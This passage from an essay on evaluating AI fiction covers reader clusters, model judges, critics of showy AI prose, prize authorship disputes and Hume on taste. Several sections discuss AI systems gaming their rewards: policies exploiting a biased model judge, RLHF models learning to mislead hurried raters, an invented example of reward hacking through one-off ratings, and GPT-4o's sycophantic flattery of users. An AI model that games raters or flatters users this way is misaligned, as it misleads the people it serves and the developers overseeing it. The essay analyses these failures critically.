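| Variation in sentiment | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Spread of topics | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

In both datasets, the AI synopses were more cheerful than the human ones, with a more even tone and a steadier rhythm. The business students slightly preferred the AI synopses, while the critics strongly preferred Pron's. That fits the idea that experts care more about shifts of feeling, but the critics' preference may also be due to Pron being a much better writer than the people who summarized films for Wikipedia.

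### A judge that shares one group's taste

Suppose a model judge has Anna's weights. If a policy learns to write stories like A instead of B, the judge's score and Anna's satisfaction both rise by 0.30, while Ben's satisfaction falls by 0.30. Training on this judge therefore works as intended for a developer whose target is readers like Anna, but it could count as hacking if the target is readers like Ben.

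If the clusters are real, many people resemble Anna, and a judge that rewards complex sentences may be representing lay readers quite accurately.

Marco and colleagues didn't include a model judge, so their results don't show whether any judge has these weights. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) provides some evidence that a judge's scores can predict one group's preferences but not another's. A model judge's novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and a large online crowd. Its scores for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context, predicted only the crowd's. However, the crowd and the experts chose between different texts, and the judge was known to be poor at scoring pragmaticality.

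The weighted sum also can't show when more of a feature stops improving a story for a reader. If Anna's weight on sentence complexity is positive, the formula predicts that she will like a story more with every added clause, no matter how many it already has. A forest can learn that a reader prefers a moderate amount of a feature, but only within the range of texts the reader rated.

### Importance doesn't say whether readers liked a feature

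Carla dislikes easy reading. She gives readability a weight of −0.8 and range of themes a weight of 0.2, so story A is worth −0.66 to her and story B −0.16. She picks B, while Anna picks A. But readability predicts each woman's choices about equally well, so it would have similar importance in their forests, and the algorithm would probably put Anna and Carla in the same cluster.

This seriously weakens any defense of a judge that relies on the clusters. Readers who love long sentences and readers who hate them may both be "surface-focused", so a judge that rewards long sentences can please some surface-focused readers while annoying others. The paper's formula excludes Carla because it allows only weights of zero or more.

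To see which features each group favored, Marco and colleagues compared the average features of the texts each group tended to prefer. The business students leaned toward AI synopses, which had longer and more complex sentences, so the researchers infer that surface-focused readers like elaborate prose if it is easy to read. But the AI synopses differed from the human ones in many other ways, including cheerfulness, and the students chose them only 57.6% of the time. The critics also preferred the synopses with longer sentences, so sentence length doesn't clearly separate the groups.

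The evidence on vocabulary is worse. For the short synopses, the variety score averages −646 for those written by people and −239 for those written by AI, which the researchers read as richer vocabulary in the AI texts. But their formula divides a text's length by a count, which can't give a negative number, so there must be an error. Until someone corrects it, the scores don't show that these readers like varied vocabulary. The readability formula assumes a sample of 30 sentences, but an 80-word synopsis has about three.

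Even without these errors, a preference for "richness" in this dataset would not be evidence that lay readers enjoy ornate prose, because no feature counts how many figures of speech a text contains. Rhetorical variety counts kinds of device, so a story with thirty similes scores no higher on it than a story with one. The AI synopses that the students preferred had fewer kinds of device than the human ones.

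A signed estimate would be more useful, like those Ismayilzada and colleagues calculated for the number of distinct words in a story. Marco and colleagues could get something similar from their existing forests by raising one feature at a time and recording whether each reader's predicted preference rises or falls.

### No lay reader and critic rated the same text

Each dataset had only one kind of reader. When the algorithm separated lay readers from experts, it may therefore have been separating people who read 80-word synopses from people who read full stories.

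Differences between the texts alone could produce such a split. A feature that hardly varies can't help predict anyone's choices. A short synopsis has little room for a shift of feeling or a second theme, and contains on average about one kind of rhetorical device, versus about ten in the *New Yorker* set. If a critic had rated only the short synopses, the critic's forest would have had little besides sentences and vocabulary to base predictions on, and the critic might have looked surface-focused too.

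Length alone may also explain why both groups seemed to value originality. The paper's measure of originality adds up how unpredictable each word is to a language model, without dividing by the number of words, so longer texts tend to score higher. The totals are about 1,000 for the short synopses and more than 20,000 for the *New Yorker* stories.

The business students make up 68 of the 101 readers, so the lay cluster largely describes one group of students. Some of them also saw labels identifying who wrote the synopses, which affected their ratings. Three of the critics read Pron's Spanish beside GPT-4's English, so language may have influenced their choices.

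The obvious remedy is to have both groups rate the same texts, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did with their imitations. The gap they found suggests that expertise matters, but their experiment doesn't show which of the 17 features caused the gap.

### Two groups, or as many tastes as readers?

An algorithm set to find two clusters will return two, even if readers' tastes vary smoothly from one person to the next. Marco and colleagues used standard checks to choose two clusters, but those checks can't show that everyone in a cluster wants the same thing.

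Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) doubt that grouping readers helps much. In *Are some books better than others?*, they analyzed 566,121 Goodreads ratings. Differences between books explained only 3.5% of the variation, while differences between readers explained 30.3%. The books' share rose to just 3.9% when they kept only readers who had liked other books in the same genre, and to 7.7% among frequent reviewers. They conclude that "extreme perspectivism" is justified.

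The 30.3% may overstate how much readers' tastes differ. It measures how high each person's ratings run, so someone who gives everything five stars adds to it without having unusual taste. Rescaling the ratings, as Marco and colleagues did, would remove this difference. Most real differences in taste are in the remaining two thirds of the variation, mixed with chance. Goodreads users also mostly rate published books they chose to read, and they would surely agree more about a policy's garbled output.

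At 3.5%, a few ratings are still a weak basis for comparing books. A book would need about 27 ratings before real differences between books accounted for half the variation in average scores. Most of the experiments on AI stories collected far fewer per story.

### GPT-5's stories and a nearly unanimous judge

The newest AI systems in the five datasets are chatbots from 2023, and a fine-tuned version of BART, a small model from 2019, wrote the short synopses. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applied a similar view of disagreement to stories by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and compared readers with a model judge on the same pairs.

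Seven English and psychology undergraduates read 60 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair shared a premise, but one was by a model trained for reasoning and the other by a model without that training. The students chose the story they preferred overall. The judge, a combination of several models, scored each story on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and its choice was the story with the higher average.

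| Reasoning model and rival | Students choosing the reasoning model | Judge choosing the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, normal effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |

The students barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.07. One student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%. If all seven had shared the same leaning, chance would rarely have moved anyone more than about 13 points from the average of 55.2%. Carelessness could produce an alpha this low, but it wouldn't easily explain why individuals leaned so consistently one way.

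The students' comments also suggest differences in taste. In comments on one pair of stories, quoted in a September version of the paper, one student found a story more engaging because it was "straightforward", while a second student preferred the other for going deeper into a god's character. Overall, the students tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59), the opposite of what Marco and colleagues inferred about surface-focused readers.

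The judge could be nearly unanimous without being biased. If 60% of readers prefer GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always picks the more popular story will pick GPT-5 every time. The DeepSeek result is harder to defend, because the judge chose R1 in 95% of pairs while the students leaned slightly toward V3. That lean could be chance, but an even split among readers wouldn't justify such a strong preference for R1 either.

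The researchers had also checked this judge against people on an earlier set of 97 stories, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings, which is high for fiction. Those stories varied more in quality, so readers agreed about them more easily. A developer who ran the same check could have trusted the judge and then trained a policy on distinctions that readers didn't make.

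## Critics' case against showy AI fiction, and whose taste should count

Much of the criticism of ornate AI prose dates from early 2025, when people were sharing fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and one story by an unreleased OpenAI model. Critics complained that both models relied on the same few showy tricks, while several established writers admired the OpenAI story. Ratings can reveal such disagreement, but a developer still has to decide whose taste the model should satisfy.

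### The same tricks from two models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the story on X. The blogger Zvi reproduced it in *They Took MY Job?* with the prompt, which asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". (Metafiction is fiction about its own telling.) The narrator is an AI that describes its instructions, then invents a woman called Mila. She has it imitate Kai, a man she has lost, and eventually stops coming back.

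The blogger nostalgebraist criticized both models in the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes". Both the title and the essay's term for flashy phrases, "eyeball kicks", come from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. A good writer may use an eyeball kick where a scene needs one, but nostalgebraist objected that these models crammed them in everywhere.

Nostalgebraist and another critic, Coagulopath, also listed habits shared by several models. One is reusing a small stock of all-purpose images, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Another is pairing something abstract or bodiless with something physical. In one story, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman finds her own shadow coiled under the kitchen table.

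One example comes near the end of the OpenAI story, where the narrator explains how it wrote about mourning: "I introduced absence and latency, like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens." The first half is clever. Writers introduce characters, so "introduced" works in two senses, and "latency" is the delay before a computer responds, which suits a narrator waiting for someone who won't return. The second half adds much less. It sounds wistful, but we learn nothing from it about Mila or Kai, and a kitchen with people drinking tea in it isn't empty. The image does connect to an untouched kitchen and a cracked mug earlier in the story, but "like guests who leave wet umbrellas in dark hallways" would work just as well.

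The marigolds in the same story work better. Kai always planted them too early and shrugged off the frost by saying that some things don't mind the cold. We learn something about him from this, and it gives the orange flowers in the final scene a meaning they wouldn't otherwise have.

The story has roughly 1,200 words and at least nine similes using "like", two of them involving stones. Few are bad on their own, but by the ninth a reader may have stopped picturing them. They are much milder than the nonsense Heilig gave to GPT models. A reader can find a meaning for nearly all of them, so whether there are too many is more a matter of taste.

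A commenter on a blog post by the critic Justis Mills reported that R1 had written nearly the same story when given Altman's prompt, and suspected that OpenAI had reused DeepSeek's training method. The prompt is a simpler explanation, since a request for metafiction about AI strongly suggests an AI narrator.

### Writers who admired the story

The novelist Jeanette Winterson called the story "beautiful and moving", and the novelist Kamila Shamsie also enjoyed it, according to The Express Tribune (2025). In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, the journalist Ingram thought it was "pretty good" and expected that opinion to be unpopular. TechRadar praised it more strongly in *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*.

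Ingram reports that Winterson thought machines can't feel but people can teach them "what feeling feels like". She was moved by the narrator's grasp of how little it understands.

The narrative scholars Stefan Iversen and Jim Phelan tried out a sympathetic reading on the podcast Project Narrative (2025). They found three levels in the story: Mila's loss, the AI that narrates it, and whoever typed the prompt. Mila's part has a clear arc and a partly open ending. She may have stopped visiting because her grief had eased or because she'd given up on the machine. But people tell stories for a reason, and Iversen thought AI stories leave readers wanting a purpose behind the structure.

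A well-built story can still have too many similes, so a sound structure doesn't answer nostalgebraist's criticism. A better defense is that the narrator is a machine that admits its grief is mimicry, so slightly hollow phrases are in character. That may excuse this story, but it wouldn't excuse the same habits in a story about another subject, such as a divorce.

Skeptics thought the admirers were responding to the novelty. *MFA vs. LLM* argued that nobody would have cared about the story if a literary magazine had published it under a human name, and doubted that Winterson really loved it. Mills made a similar point in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, noting that every viral piece of DeepSeek's creative writing was about AI itself. Mills found AI fiction "passable" at best, without the chill that the best very short human stories give the reader.

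Novelty probably helped the story's reception. An AI label usually lowers ratings, but the readers in those experiments weren't hearing about an exciting new model from the head of OpenAI. A blind test wouldn't fully settle how much novelty mattered, because Winterson admired the story partly as a machine's account of itself. If a person had written it, the same lines would be an impersonation, and a reader could reasonably like them less.

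Whatever the reason for their praise, Winterson and Shamsie are accomplished novelists, so this wasn't a dispute between experts and everyone else.

### Why a good trick goes stale

In May 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander turned nostalgebraist's complaint into a general theory of taste. He argues that bad taste is the overuse of easy-to-produce effects that nearly everyone likes at first but that irritate people who have seen a lot of them. Good taste, in his view, means holding back on these effects so that the audience can notice subtler patterns that are much harder to make.

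He mainly compares AI fiction to art for small children, which is packed with rainbows, sparkles, flowers and smiling animals because children like them all. He thinks AI fiction comes from a similar process, in which a model of limited ability is under heavy pressure to please raters with little training. The model can't reliably produce a subtle story, but it can learn that "echo" and "whisper" sound good and that pairing an object with an abstraction sounds deep. Such phrases impress the rater for the half second before they become obviously empty, so the model is rewarded.

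Alexander sees the same incentives in a Kenyan school exam. A Kenyan writer, responding to claims that people like them sound like ChatGPT, had described memorizing opening proverbs and lists of "wow words" for an English essay worth 40 marks. Alexander points out that pupils with limited English were trying to sound clever to examiners with limited English.

He assumes that human raters taught both models these tricks, which is doubtful for R1. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* describes a reward model for general helpfulness that the company trained on preference labels from another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. R1's style may therefore come more from a model judge than from hurried people, although V3's preferences must also have had a source. OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained its story-writing model.

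Researchers could test whether showy prose does well with newcomers and worse with people who have read a lot of it, as the theory predicts. That pattern would fit the ratings from Ismayilzada's experts, who read far more of the AI stories than the non-experts did and liked them much less.

The argument also implies, oddly, that good taste depends on what happens to be easy to produce, because an effect becomes tasteless once it is easy. Models fine-tuned on one novelist's books can already produce spare, well-observed scenes that experts like. If millions of these scenes appeared, a telling detail about a character's snack could become as tiresome as a whispering shadow.

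Alexander illustrates the problem by imagining a superintelligence that can produce our most sophisticated architecture in minutes but admires only what looks to us like a featureless sphere. He doubts that we should then stop enjoying everything else. He also isn't sure that refined taste brings more pleasure, since his young daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything.

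### Expert judges and a disputed prize

A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize tested the authority of expert readers. In May, readers accused the Caribbean regional winner of using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and cleared the writer, and nobody has publicly proved that AI wrote any of the winning story.

According to The Free Press (2026), the competition narrowed 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. A team of readers made the first cut, and a five-member panel chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty made the later ones. The foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that at least seven people read each winning story.

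The accusation rested mainly on style and software. Scroll.in quoted a researcher at Pangram, which makes the AI detector, who said that three of the year's five winners seemed partly or wholly AI-written, while no winner from before 2025 did. *Granta*, the literary magazine that published the winning stories online, also asked the chatbot Claude about the Caribbean story. Claude called it "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but picked out passages that didn't fit that conclusion. *Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), wrote that "perhaps we never will know".

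The foundation didn't use AI detectors, because of concerns about ownership and consent and because detectors can't give conclusive evidence on their own. It interviewed all five winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced that it was satisfied AI had not written the winning stories. The disputed story then won the overall prize, and Doughty called it "original, poetic and deeply moving" in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

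The clearance didn't restore everyone's confidence. *Granta* ended its long partnership with the prize, a sign of how seriously publishers now treat doubts about authorship, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026). The winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing then faced a similar accusation. Its organizers also examined drafts and timestamps, found that the author had spent 27 hours on the story, and let the award stand, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). NPR noted that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias in whose work people choose to check.

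Drafts and timestamps are better evidence of who wrote a story than its style is. If some people learn at school to write in a way that others associate with ChatGPT, readers can't tell who wrote a showy sentence from its style.

The author's identity also doesn't determine whether the story is good. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) called it "not particularly good", as did many people online. Much of the discussion was about lines such as one describing a woman with "the kind of walking that made benches become men". The line is certainly an eyeball kick, but it also makes some sense if it means that men sitting as still as benches come to life when she walks past. The judges who found the story poetic and the critics who found it strained may have understood that line equally well.

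If the judges were right about the story, a developer who penalized every eyeball kick would penalize some excellent writing. If the critics were right, seven or more careful readers from the literary world missed a serious weakness. People who know fiction well disagree about eyeball kicks, so a developer who trains on expert taste still has to choose which experts to use.

Reading conditions also affect which stories are chosen. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) drew on the experience of being shortlisted for the prize in 2020. First readers for magazines and prizes are often volunteers with hundreds of stories to read, and Kejera thinks they naturally favor stories whose scope they can grasp quickly. In 2026 the prize's first cut removed more than 97% of the entries, so the experts on the panel could choose only from the remaining stories.

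Kejera also reread every winner since 2012 to test some critics' claim that the prize rewards a postcolonial formula. The stories shared some habits, such as getting to the point within two paragraphs, and many used fragmented structures. But they ranged from a Kafkaesque story about imprisonment to science fiction, and Kejera concluded that they were hardly formulaic.

### The case for lay taste, and how a model can game lay raters

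Most people who read AI fiction have no literary training, and they are the ones spending time on it. If they like a closing line that states the theme, a developer who trains a model to avoid it because critics dislike it is deciding for readers what they should enjoy. Such paternalism is harder to defend in fiction than in medicine, where a bad choice can injure someone.

Readers can ask a chatbot for plainer or fancier prose, but many people never change a default, so it matters whose taste sets it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. One default prose style couldn't suit them all either, because lay readers differ widely, even within the groups that Marco and colleagues identified.

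A critic of ornate prose can accept all of this and still deny that quick ratings show what lay readers want. A model trained on people's ratings can learn to game them much as it games a model judge, for instance by using features that earn high ratings only because the rater is in a hurry.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long passage. After RLHF, which trains the model on a reward meant to reflect human approval, people approved of more answers, but the answers were no more accurate, and people were more likely to accept wrong ones. The equivalent mistake with fiction is a high rating that the reader would later want to take back.

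Even a careful, honest rater can mislead the training program if they read only one story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader always gives a plain story 6 out of 10. The first showy story gets a 7, but each one after that gets 0.2 less, because the tricks are becoming familiar:

enjoyment of showy story number k = 7 − 0.2 × (k − 1)

| Showy stories read | Enjoyment of the latest | Average so far | Average for plain stories |
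|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

If each rater reads one story, showy prose wins by a full point, and training will produce more of it. A subscriber who reads 20 of the resulting stories will enjoy them less than they would 20 plain ones. Hiring a thousand more raters wouldn't help, because each would also read only one story. If the goal is to please subscribers, this is reward hacking, even though no model judge is involved.

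### Hume's practised judges

David Hume made the classic case for expert taste in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on people's responses, but he thought some people were better equipped to judge it. He retells an episode from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

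The tasters noticed something real, and a good reader can do the same. When an expert in Chakrabarty's experiment asked why technicolor would unspool, the expert was pointing out a mismatch that anyone could find in the sentence. A reader who missed it had overlooked the mismatch rather than shown a different taste.

Hume's ideal critic has good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Where such critics agree, their joint verdict sets the standard of taste. Hume also thought time helped test a work's quality, since a work still admired after two thousand years, like Homer's, can't owe its reputation to fashion. He also allowed for differences in taste that aren't mistakes, such as loving Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty.

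At least in Chakrabarty's experiment, experts agreed with one another more than ordinary readers did, so their choices give developers a clearer signal for training. But real experts often fall short of Hume's description. A prize reader with hundreds of entries is practiced but has little time for each one, and a critic who knows that AI wrote a story may be prejudiced.

In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who isn't an ideal critic should care what ideal critics enjoy. Telling a reader who likes ChatGPT's imitation of Plath that a better-trained reader would prefer Plath's own work doesn't give them a reason to switch. Levinson answered, roughly, that such critics are reliable guides to works that can offer more rewarding experiences. That's a good reason for a reader who wants to put in the effort, but someone who wants a ten-minute story before bed can reasonably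 ignore the critics' advice.

### What readers would still like later

Hume valued practice partly because some kinds of beauty please only at first. He described one that is "florid and superficial" and "soon palls upon the taste", and he recommended going over a work more than once before judging it. This suggests aiming for what readers would still like after rereading a story or reading many others like it. That target doesn't depend on anyone's credentials, and it avoids most of the paternalism because readers correct their own first impressions.

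An experiment with paintings suggests that exposure can have this effect. Psychologists had usually found the opposite, that people come to like things more just from seeing them repeatedly. James Cutting had reported this *mere exposure effect* after briefly showing students Impressionist paintings during lectures. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues used a similar method with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a hugely popular American painter of glowing cottages, and the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. Repeated viewing lowered students' liking for the Kinkades but did not clearly lower their liking for the Millais paintings.

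The researchers thought the students might have been noticing the Kinkades' flaws. The students may instead have gotten bored, since Kinkade's cottages look very much alike. The distinction may not matter much for AI fiction, because sameness is one of critics' main complaints. But seeing a slide for a few seconds is very different from rereading a story, and one painter can't represent all bad art.

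A case involving far more people came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

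The warning signs before release were faint. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

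The experts' unease turned out to be a better guide than the early approval, but user feedback over that weekend also helped change OpenAI's mind. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The rollback is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because flattery can push someone to act on their anger, while an overwritten story wastes the reader's time. The update also combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up button.

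The hardest part of aiming for considered taste is deciding how much consideration to require. In the invented table, showy stories come out ahead for someone who reads ten and behind for someone who reads twelve, and neither number is correct. Almost everything gets tiresome eventually, including plain prose, so a developer who waited until readers were thoroughly bored might end up rewarding novelty for its own sake. Plenty of good writing is also meant to be read once, and it isn't a failure if, like a joke, it loses some of its effect when repeated.

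A developer could choose how much of a model's prose people read before judging it, based on how the model will be used. For a birthday card, the first impression is nearly all that matters. For an app that sells a new story every night, the company could ask subscribers to compare its stories with plainer ones in their first week and again after three months, without telling them which is which. It would also need to count the people who cancelled in between, since they are the most likely to have tired of the prose.
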